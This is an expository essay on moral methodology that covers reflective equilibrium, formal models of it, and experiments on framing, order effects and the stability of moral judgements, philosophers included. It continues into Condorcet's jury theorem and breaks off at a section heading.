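Suppose a woman on the staff of the charitable fund earns $50,000 a year and wants to know how much of it she owes to strangers in poor countries. She starts by collecting the moral judgements she already holds. These can be about single cases or very general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. She writes down six:

- **A.** Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins a $200 pair of shoes.
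- **B.** Someone on an ordinary income may spend $200 on a concert instead of giving it to a malaria charity.
- **C.** How far away people are makes no difference in itself to what we owe them.
- **D.** Parents may spend more on their own children than on other people's.
- **E.** Charities that telephone people at home deserve nothing.
- **F.** I have given enough this year and can keep my bonus.

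Next she filters the list. Rawls set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. She wrote E while angry, just after a pushy phone call, and F is about her own money, so she removes both.

B is harder, because anyone with money to spare gains from it. She keeps it because she would say the same about a stranger's concert ticket, but a stricter person might reject it. The same filter would exclude the views of people who need the malaria nets, since they have a stake too. McPherson similarly objects that the filter would have us discount what oppressed people think about oppression.

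Then she looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgements. One, from Peter Singer, is that we must prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. It explains A and C, but it rules out the concert and probably much of what parents spend on their children. A second principle is that we only have to help people whose need we encounter in person. That fits A, B and D but contradicts C. A third is that everyone must spend a fair share of their income, say 10%, on preventing severe harm, wherever the victims are, and may spend the rest as they like.

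The third principle looks promising until she tries it on a new case, in which someone who has already given 10% walks past the pond. She can't accept that this person is allowed to leave the child to drown, so she adds a duty to help in any sudden emergency that nobody else will deal with. She also revises B, so that the concert is fine only for people who have given their share. She has now changed both a principle and a judgement.

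So far this is "narrow" reflective equilibrium. The "wide" version brings in everything else she believes that bears on the question. Some of these beliefs are factual: MacAskill and colleagues' figure for malaria nets was about $100 per extra year of healthy life, but if the nets were sitting in a warehouse, she would have no duty to pay for more. Others are philosophical. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) gives an example from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Rawls thought that people are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought this separation was less deep, which makes such trade-offs easier to defend. If Parfit convinces her, she may move towards Singer's principle.

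In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight defends Daniels's condition that background theories used in this way must rest on different judgements from the ones the principle is meant to explain. Someone who believes that people are separate only because it lets her keep B is counting B twice.

Suppose she settles on the third principle and gives $5,000 a year, enough for about 50 healthy years of life. A colleague on the same salary follows the same method from the same six judgements, but he finds Singer's principle more convincing than B or D. He gives up both judgements and donates $25,000 a year, enough for about 250 healthy years.

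### Do coherence and stability indicate truth?

The method is meant to make a person's moral views coherent, so that their principles explain their judgements and none of their views contradict each other. It is also meant to make those views stable, since someone who has already considered the arguments against a view is unlikely to abandon it when they hear them again.

But coherence, like consistency, does not guarantee truth. Kauppinen and Hirvelä consider several responses to this problem. One is that coherence makes moral beliefs true, but then torture could be wrong for one person and fine for another. They prefer the more modest view that the starting judgements must have some credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase.

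Witnesses show how this could work. Suppose two witnesses answer the same yes-or-no question independently, each is right with probability *r*, and beforehand the two answers were equally likely. If the witnesses agree, the chance that they are right is

*r*² / (*r*² + (1 − *r*)²)

When *r* is 60%, agreement raises the chance to about 69%. When it is 50%, agreement changes nothing, and when it is 40%, the chance falls to about 31%. So agreement is good evidence only if the witnesses are better than chance.

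The woman in the example has weaker evidence than someone who hears two independent witnesses agree, because her judgements share a source and she edited some of them until they agreed. If witnesses compare notes and change their stories until they match, the match is hardly evidence of anything. A principle gains some support when it fits judgements she hadn't considered when she adopted it. The 10% principle failed a test of this kind in the pond case.

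Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, treats stability as the main virtue a considered judgement can have. Instability is a bad sign, since nobody should build a principle on a view they would drop as soon as they calmed down. But errors can be stable too. McPherson's example is the gambler's fallacy, such as thinking that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Some people still endorse it after reflection, and a sound argument against it may not move them. McPherson admits to losing money as a teenager by betting against a friend who had just clearly explained the right answer to a probability puzzle.

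### Bad starting points

Singer objected in 1974 that our moral judgements may come from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex, or customs that helped some group survive long ago. If so, making them coherent would only organise our prejudices. Psychologists have since found that the wording and order of cases can shift people's moral judgements.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä have two replies. First, nobody can say that an influence distorts moral judgement without making some moral assumptions. For example, evolution may well have led us to believe that pain is bad, but pain is bad, so the influence didn't distort our judgement. Second, a person who discounts their judgements after learning that wording affects them is doing what wide reflective equilibrium requires. Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede that the second reply only helps people who know about the distortion. Others will go on relying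 on the distorted judgement.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed the point with a more extreme case, a person whose considered judgements include a duty to kill someone at random now and then. Yuri Cath replied that a single judgement like this would not survive the process, because it would clash with nearly everything else the person believed. To keep it, they would need many other bad judgements, and probably bad background theories too. This reply is reassuring about isolated mistakes, but less so about slaveholders, whose beliefs about race, property and religion could all support one another.

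As a remedy, Knight suggests that people study the moral views of others, including people in other societies, and look for experiences that offset the limits of their own upbringing. For instance, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. The fund's employee could talk to families who sleep under the nets. This would probably improve her judgement, though she would have to decide which experiences would correct a bias and which would add one.

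Knight would also include judgements that people hold with little confidence. Suppose one principle matches ten judgements that I hold weakly, and a rival matches only one that I hold firmly. If I exclude the weak judgements at the start, the rival wins automatically, even though the ten together might outweigh the one. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* goes further and argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter.

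Kelly and McGrath's general conclusion, as Lenman sets it out, is that reflective equilibrium is not enough. Its results depend on the starting judgements, so we need some reason to trust those judgements that doesn't come from the method itself. And if we have another way of finding moral truths, the method may be unnecessary.

The first part of this argument seems right and brings back the circularity problem. The second part goes too far. Rough measurements can be worth combining even when each has some value on its own, and the philosopher Mark van Roojen, whom Kauppinen and Hirvelä quote, makes the same point about intuitions. A source that is only somewhat reliable can be part of a more reliable process.

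### Seeking agreement

Lenman answers Kelly and McGrath by denying that moral inquiry is an attempt to discover facts that exist independently of us. On his view, people are trying to find moral rules they can all accept and live by, which is closer to politics than to science. Since the aim is to work out how we are going to live together, the starting judgements only need to be ours and don't have to match any independent reality.

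This removes the demand for an independent source of moral knowledge, but who counts as "us" becomes very important. A community of well-off donors could agree, stably and after long reflection, that they owe distant strangers nothing. Lenman wants the conversation to include everyone, and acknowledges that this is itself a moral commitment. The strangers could at least be included, but hens can't take part, so someone would have to speak for them, and the participants would first have to agree that hens matter enough to be represented.

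Pragmatists, in the tradition of the American philosopher John Dewey, offer a related version of the method. They treat moral inquiry as a way of solving practical problems and don't expect to find certain foundations. Otto Neurath's picture of sailors repairing their ship at sea, plank by plank, fits this idea. People start with the views they have, revise the ones that cause trouble, act on the result, and revise again in light of what happens. A view is good enough when it has survived enough testing for people to act on it.

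This adds information that reflection alone can't supply. The fund's staff could all give 10% for a year. They might find that it was easy, or that half of them resented it and stopped. They would also learn what the money achieved. But they would need a moral view to decide whether the experiment had worked. For example, a 1% pledge would be easier to keep than a 10% one but would help a tenth as many people.

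### Computer models of the method

Reflective equilibrium is hard to test because nobody has defined it exactly. Kauppinen and Hirvelä list eight choices that anyone using it has to make, such as whether the judgements belong to one person or a group. With two options for each choice, there are 256 versions of the method.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned one version of the method into a computer model. The model represents a topic as a fixed set of sentences and a list of which follow from which. A person's "commitments" are the sentences they accept, and their "theory" is a consistent set of principles chosen from the same sentences. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores.

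| Score | What lowers it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and implications of the theory that the person doesn't accept | 0.35 |
| Systematicity | Having more principles, or principles with fewer consequences | 0.55 |
| Faithfulness | Starting commitments that the person has since denied or dropped | 0.10 |

The overall score is the weighted sum of the three. The computer holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest overall score. Then it holds that theory fixed and finds the best commitments, and it repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

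A stable end point isn't always the best one, because the computer changes only the theory or the commitments at each step, never both. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% of the end points had the highest score possible for that start. About 71% of all the runs also met a stricter standard, in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. When Beisbart and colleagues instead varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and about 57%.

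These are high success rates, but they measure only coherence, and the model would work equally well on a set of moral errors.

One of the small examples shows how two careful people can reach different conclusions. It has two incompatible principles, P and Q, and five other claims. P implies claims 1, 2 and 3 and the denial of claim 4. Q implies claims 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of claim 2. A person starts by accepting all five claims and neither principle. P and Q fit these commitments equally well, so the computer breaks the tie at random. If it picks P, the person rejects claim 4 and drops claim 5. If it picks Q, they reject claim 2 and drop claim 1. Two people could therefore start with identical opinions, weigh everything identically, and finish by agreeing only about claim 3. If claims 2 and 4 have right answers, one of the two people must be wrong about each.

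Different starting commitments can also lead to the same end point. In the same example, three other sets of starting commitments, one of them contradictory, all led to P.

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four variants of the model on larger sets of sentences. All four did well at removing contradictions, but overall only a fairly low share of end points met the stricter standard. Results varied a lot with the weights. In the variants with a simpler scoring rule, the best outcome fits the theory perfectly whenever account has more weight than faithfulness, and keeps every starting commitment when faithfulness has more weight. So whether the fund's employee may ever give up a judgement she started with could depend on which of the two weights is slightly larger, and Rawls's description doesn't fix those weights.

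The models are also far smaller than real moral arguments. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem, about when it is permissible to kill one person to save five, uses 25 sentences. According to Freivogel and Cacean, a computer that checked every possible set of commitments for this reconstruction would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets at each step.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who meet cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. For duties to strangers, the features might be whether the victim is nearby, whether the danger is immediate, whether helping would take little sacrifice, whether anyone else could help, and whether you caused the problem. A principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases can differ from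 it. With five features there are 32 possible cases and 128 possible end points, excluding those where a person accepts every case or none.

When a simulated person's intuition about a case conflicted with their principle, they could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the typical case, or change the limit. If the ten people started with different principles, they usually reached close to ten different end points. They agreed much more when they all started with the same principle, considered the cases in the same order, and had the same habits for resolving conflicts, but even then they didn't always agree. More intuitions generally drove them further apart, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently.

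Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would find it no easier to converge, because the model makes it easy for each person to reach an equilibrium. That doesn't quite follow, because the simulated people can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, which makes their early choices unusually important. Rawls allowed people to revise any judgement at any time. The simulated people also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would help. So the simulations show that the method doesn't guarantee agreement, even from a shared starting point, but we can't infer from them how often real people would disagree.

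### Is the method any help in choosing how to inquire?

McPherson objects instead that wide reflective equilibrium can't help settle disputes about how to do ethics, such as whether to trust intuitions about single cases or general principles. A theory of method ought to help with these, but wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider all reasonable arguments, including the disputed ones about method.

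The fund's employee runs into this problem with B and D. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that evidence about the origins of our judgements about duties and rights discredits those judgements. If Greene is right, she should perhaps have removed D before she began. McPherson thinks Greene's argument is unsound but reasonable enough that the method requires the employee to consider it. She gets no help deciding how much weight to give it, because the method's only instruction is to consider the arguments and see what she thinks. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that on one reading it becomes a truism about judging arguments on their merits.

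One could make the method more demanding by requiring people to start with reasonable judgements and revise them in reasonable ways. McPherson replies that almost everyone already agrees with that, and that the disputes are about which judgements and revisions are reasonable.

It is also not obvious that ordinary people should imitate an ideal thinker who has considered every argument. McPherson compares this to chess, where a player with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but an ordinary player who tried this would play worse than usual. The order in which people hear arguments may also affect what they conclude, in which case there may be no single answer to what someone would believe after hearing them all.

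Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept much of the case against reflective equilibrium as a route to truth, but defend it as the best feasible way to reach moral understanding, by which they mean knowing why something is right or wrong and what would change the answer. Someone who knows that bombing innocent civilians is wrong, but holds a moral theory that permits it, couldn't explain why it is wrong or say when a similar act might be justified.

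Kauppinen and Hirvelä acknowledge that this kind of understanding still depends on true beliefs, so the method can't guarantee it. They also claim that people who start from supposedly self-evident principles, as Singer recommends, are far more likely to reach abhorrent conclusions, but they offer no evidence about how often either approach goes wrong.

Still, working through the steps is useful even to people who reach mistaken conclusions. The fund's employee can now say which judgements support her 10% principle and what would make her give more. If the fund's director did the same for the split between nets and hens, a critic who thought the split was wrong could see which judgement to challenge.

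## Experiments and surveys on individual moral judgement

Reflective equilibrium, like most moral methods, starts from people's judgements about particular cases. If those judgements change with the wording of a question, the order of the cases or the day people are asked, they are an unreliable starting point. Psychologists can test for such changes without knowing which judgements are right.

### Wording

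In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In the first group 72% preferred the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

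McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants, in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They measured the effect of wording with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. In experiments that showed each wording to different people, *d* averaged 0.50. On a question that divides people evenly, that is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% choosing an option.

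The published experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak results were oddly scarce, and many results sat just past the conventional threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing results to correct for this, *d* fell to 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%. The correction is crude, but it did not eliminate the effect.

Most of the evidence also comes from one problem and its close variants. Of roughly 240 estimates, 116 used the original disease problem and another 91 used close variants. In the original problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of lives has no reason to prefer either. The wording may often influence a choice between options people consider equally good, rather than change a firm moral view. Some psychologists also suspect that people read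 "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

Even a precise average wouldn't show how many people the wording affects. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of a policy under one wording, and 40 out of a similar 100 approve under another. The share of people whose answer depends on the wording could be anything from 20% to 100%. It would be 20% if 20 of the 60 who approved in the first group would have disapproved under the second wording and everyone else would have answered the same way. It would be 100% if all 60 would have disapproved and the other 40 would have approved, since that also leaves 40 approving.

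McDonald and colleagues say that an earlier, more reassuring review made this mistake. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, had concluded that about 80% of the moral intuitions in such experiments don't change. To find out how many change, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgements was now stronger.

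### Disgust

Some more dramatic findings have fared badly. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt reported hypnotising people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often", and then giving them short stories that contained it. One story was about a student representative who picked discussion topics that would interest both students and professors. About a third of those who felt disgust found something wrong with this. One explained that "it just seems like he's up to something".

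Other psychologists used foul smells, dirty rooms and unpleasant film clips, often with only a few dozen participants per group. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled these experiments and found an average effect of only *d* = 0.11, which fell to about zero after correcting for unpublished results. Several attempts to repeat related experiments, in which people washed their hands or unscrambled sentences about cleanliness, also failed. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) argues that psychologists once took both kinds of effect as evidence that barely noticeable influences change our judgements, but only framing effects, which depend on how a question is presented, have held up.

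### The same question a week later

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should make the sacrifice. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

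About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Many of these changes were only in emphasis, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Just over half of the participants crossed it on at least one dilemma. The crossing rate was 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five, and 20% for the least stable dilemma.

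A change of mind is not a fault if a good argument caused it. To check whether this explained the changes, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again, whereas one would expect someone who had settled on a new view for a good reason to keep it. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Scores on an open-mindedness questionnaire didn't predict who would change their ratings.

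Some of the shift in answers may be due to carelessness. People paid a dollar to answer questions about hypothetical deaths might answer more consistently if the deaths were real. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a more realistic choice, asking participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial questions, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

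Under the consistency bound, average accuracy can still be as high as 93% with a 14% reversal rate. People disagree with one another much more often than they reverse their own judgements.

### Do philosophers do better?

Moral philosophers think about such cases for a living, so their judgements might be steadier. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested this twice, mainly with versions of the trolley problem. In their Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path.

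In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities rated pairs of cases in varying order. Some pairs were trolley cases, and others were about moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl) or acts and omissions (snatching a drowning person's life vest, or failing to offer your own).

Most people disapprove of Push whichever case they read first, but their view of Switch depends on the order. If they have just condemned Push, they tend to rate Switch lower to match. Among philosophers, 54% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. The share went from 55% to 71% among other academics, and from 53% to 68% among people outside universities. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, it went from 50% to 75%. Averaged over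 all three types of case, philosophers' judgements were no less affected by order than anyone else's.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports a more worrying effect of case order, on philosophers' support for a general moral principle. After the cases, participants answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why it might be acceptable to divert the boxcar but not to push someone in front of it. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first supported the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases favoured the same answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among specialists in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

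By then everyone had read all the cases, so the groups had the same information. Schwitzgebel interprets the result to mean that philosophers' training helped them less in applying principles than in finding principles to justify judgements they had already made. If he is right, this is a problem for reflective equilibrium, in which principles are supposed to correct judgements about cases.

The second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested philosophers under more favorable conditions. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was Push for half the participants and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the bystander pulls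 a lever that drops someone into the boxcar's path, so there is no physical contact. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Size of shift (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average across both groups, people rated Switch slightly good or slightly bad depending on where it came in the order. The effect of order was about the same size in each group. The experiment was big enough that it would very probably have detected even a small advantage for philosophers. There was a hint of such an advantage in how often people rated the two cases equally, but it could easily have been chance.

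Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect. They made these participants wait 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This group took about twice as long to answer as the other participants. They were also less likely to rate the two cases equally (39% against 54%), so the instructions had some effect, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much as it did the others.

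The order of the cases had no less effect on the philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem and double effect (about 20%), or on those who said that they had held a stable opinion before the experiment (40%). Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The difference was smaller among other philosophers (42% and 52%), but this is weak evidence that order affects specialists more, because there were only 99 specialists and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons.

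Philosophers were just as susceptible to wording as other academics. In versions of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of other academics. If one option is right, philosophers chose it either 55.5% or 44.5% of the time, averaged over the wordings, which is close to chance. A philosopher who considers the options equally good could reply that there was no wrong answer.

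The most worrying result from 2012, that the order of cases changed which principles philosophers accepted, did not recur in 2015. This time 59% of philosophers accepted double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% did after seeing it second. The experiment was not an exact repeat. It had no moral luck cases, and only 66 philosophers were both new to this research and in conditions close to the original. Even so, the evidence that order affects philosophers' principles now comes mostly from one experiment. In a related effect in the 2015 data, 32% of philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally *better* than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

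That matters because shifts in ratings alone can be interpreted more charitably. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post, the philosopher Sam Rickless suggested that reading Push first makes people notice that the bystander in Switch also acts to bring about a death. If so, they may have learnt something, and people who rated Switch first might have lowered their rating if they had gone back to it after reading Push. A difference in principles after everyone has read all the cases is much harder to explain this way.

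Other researchers have since confirmed the effect of order on philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Tobia et al. found that philosophers' verdicts also depended on whether they or somebody else acted in the story. This effect was about as large for philosophers as for other people, but in the opposite direction.

### The expertise defence

Before there was much evidence about philosophers themselves, some philosophers argued that experiments on undergraduates were irrelevant, a reply known as the expertise defence. Kirk Ludwig pointed out that ordinary people's bad intuitions about infinite series don't lead anyone to doubt mathematicians' intuitions. Timothy Williamson added that physicists don't stop work to study their own reliability whenever undergraduates get an experiment wrong.

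Jesper Ryberg objected that ethics differs from subjects with real experts. Beginners at mathematics or chess have no strong intuitions about a hard proof or position, which suggests that the experts' intuitions come from training, but almost everybody has strong intuitions about moral cases. Mathematicians and chess players can also check their intuitions by testing whether a proof is valid or seeing who wins the game, while in ethics the only check on an intuition is usually another intuition.

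Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, grants for the sake of argument that the comparison with mathematics and chess fails, but defends comparisons with physics, medicine and law. Ordinary people guess how objects will fall, diagnose their own illnesses and pronounce defendants guilty, and no one concludes from this that physicists, doctors and judges lack expertise. Rini responds to the concern about the missing check by saying that moral philosophers rarely let a single intuition justify itself. They rely on reflective equilibrium, much as judges compare a ruling with precedents.

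Rini's first reply is convincing. The second is weaker, because a doctor who keeps misdiagnosing appendicitis will find out when patients get worse, however well the diagnoses fit together. Rini mentions this difference in a footnote and answers that such observations may themselves depend on medical theory. Perhaps they do, but a patient's death counts as evidence whichever medical theory the doctor accepts.

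In any case, the analogy was only meant to put the burden of proof on the critics. Rini recommends that they meet this burden by testing philosophers directly, and calls the idea that philosophers are less prone to bias dubious on the evidence so far. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results and still suspect that at some level of expertise people stop being swayed. They doubt, for example, that the order of the cases would have changed Judith Jarvis Thomson's answers.

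### What philosophers believe

Surveys measure disagreement between people. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers survey in 2009, with 931 respondents from the staff of 99 leading philosophy departments. They repeated it in 2020 with a larger and broader group. Both surveys included a question about the three main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists believe in duties and rights that can forbid the act with the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do.

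| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | Deontology | 26% | 32% |
| | Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| | Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |
| Divert the trolley, killing one to save five? | Yes | 68% | 63% |
| | No | 8% | 13% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Yes | not asked | 22% |
| | No | not asked | 56% |

Support for all three theories appears to have grown mostly because the 2020 survey counted people under every theory they endorsed. The 2009 survey put anyone who accepted more than one under "other", which made up 32% of responses. The surveyed population also changed, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Still, no theory had the support of a majority of respondents in 2020, 11 years after the first survey.

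As with the survey's question about eating meat, this limits how reliable individual philosophers can be on average, though some could do better. If exactly one of the three theories is correct, at most 37% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 endorsed it. At most 63% were right about diverting the trolley and at most 56% about the footbridge, assuming those questions have answers.

Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) uses the 2009 results to argue that there has been little collective convergence on the truth about the big questions in philosophy. If there had been, philosophers would agree about them by now, and they mostly don't. In mathematics and the natural sciences, by contrast, big questions often end in near-universal agreement. Chalmers thinks this is partly because scientists can appeal to observations or proofs that their opponents also accept, whereas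 a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to reject. Philosophical arguments therefore make disagreements more sophisticated without ending them.

Chalmers accepts that some individuals may well have found the truth, and that philosophers have made other kinds of progress, such as drawing better distinctions and discovering which arguments fail. But an outsider can't tell from any of this whom to believe.

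In a 2026 statement published on Leiter Reports as *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, the philosopher Dan Kaufman objected to colleagues who justify using AI for research by saying that only the resulting truths matter. He argued that no such "pile of truths" is coming, because every significant philosophical subject, including the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists, has seen "sustained and credible disagreement for millennia".

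One reader argued that a selection effect makes philosophy's record of settling questions look worse than it is, because questions leave the subject once people learn how to settle them. Philosophers once argued about whether matter is made of atoms, for example, but that question is now part of physics. The same reader suggested that the rejection of slavery was a permanent gain in ethics. Another doubted that the gain is permanent or that philosophers deserve the credit for it.

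The reader's point about atoms is good, but it offers little reassurance about open moral questions, which are by definition among the questions left over.

Even if philosophers came to agree, they wouldn't necessarily have found the truth. Suppose half of all undergraduates would divert the trolley, and they are twice as likely as the rest to become philosophers. Two thirds of philosophers would then favour diverting it, almost exactly the share in 2009, even if none of them had learnt anything about the question.

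Michael Otsuka, who has written about trolley cases, wondered in another comment on Schwitzgebel's post whether philosophers agree about one family of these cases because of the example they met first, which would be an order effect on a whole discipline. He pointed out that most philosophers know these cases, in which the side track loops back, through an influential paper by Thomson, and think it permissible to divert the trolley. When Otsuka showed students a footbridge case first and then a new looping case, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the writers' conclusions.

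Galen Strawson, replying to Kaufman at Leiter Reports, said that philosophy is "very vulnerable to the effects of fashion", and that some past philosophers got things right that we now get wrong. On that view, agreement among philosophers in any one decade is weak evidence that their answer is correct. It would be stronger evidence if people with different training and interests had reached the same answer independently.

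### From single judgements to methods

In most of these experiments, researchers took a single answer from each person under each condition. Few people would defend that as a method of moral inquiry. A careful inquirer can ask a question in both wordings, consider the cases in both orders and return to them a month later. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of choosing one, and in the 2015 experiment it gives Switch a rating of 3.7. McDonald and colleagues, who think that wording effects make bare intuitions untrustworthy, say that moral judgements can still be justified if people support them with further reasoning, and how much support they need depends on the stakes.

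So an unstable judgement doesn't prove that a method built on many judgements is unreliable. The staff of the charitable fund could answer each question twice, in different wordings, and discard any on which they contradicted themselves. This would remove some definite errors, but not the mistakes they make consistently.

Keeping only stable judgements might also leave the staff with a sound list that doesn't help them decide how to divide the money. Participants in the kidney study wavered most when they found the decision difficult, and the staff would probably waver most over questions like how much a hen counts.

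## Groups: a voting theorem and trials of deliberation

One person's moral judgements can change with the wording of a question or from one week to the next. Pooling many people's judgements might cancel out some of these errors, just as the average of many rough measurements is usually more accurate than a single one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out conditions under which majority voting cancels out such errors.

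### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to a yes-or-no question with one correct answer. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is greater than one half. It also assumes that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one voter was right doesn't change the probability that another was. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

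Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, already a little better than one voter alone. For any odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

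Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The imaginary foundation in the first section needed an inquiry that was right more than about 73% of the time. A committee of eleven voters from the middle column is that reliable, although a single voter from that column is not.

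The last column shows the same arithmetic for people who are slightly worse than chance on a question. A large majority of them is almost certain to be wrong.

Adding voters can also lower a group's accuracy if they are less reliable than the existing ones. If someone who is right 90% of the time takes on two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, and the three decide by majority, their accuracy falls to about 79%. They would do better to give the first person's vote more weight, but they would have to know who was the most reliable.

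### Are voters better than chance?

On an open moral question, it is hard to justify the assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes themselves can't justify it. Suppose 1,000 independent voters are asked whether a hen's suffering should count for anything in public policy, and 600 say yes. That result fits equally well whether each voter is right about 60% of the time and the answer is yes, or each is right about 40% of the time and the answer is no.

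To choose between these explanations, we would need a separate reason to think that people do better than chance on this question. Lohmar's argument for trusting philosophers has the same problem. The assumption that they do is especially weak when nearly all the voters have an interest in one answer, as people who eat eggs do.

Competence also depends on how specific the question is. In a vote on whether a cage-free year for a hen is worth between 1/4,000 and 1/3,500 of a healthy human year, almost everyone would sensibly vote no, because the range is so narrow. If the true figure were in that range, those voters would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of incredible truths.

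A version of the theorem covers questions with more than two options, where the most popular option wins. Voters then only need to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. With three options, a 40% chance of choosing the right one and a 30% chance of choosing each wrong one would be enough. But we would still need to know that people lean towards the truth.

### Shared mistakes

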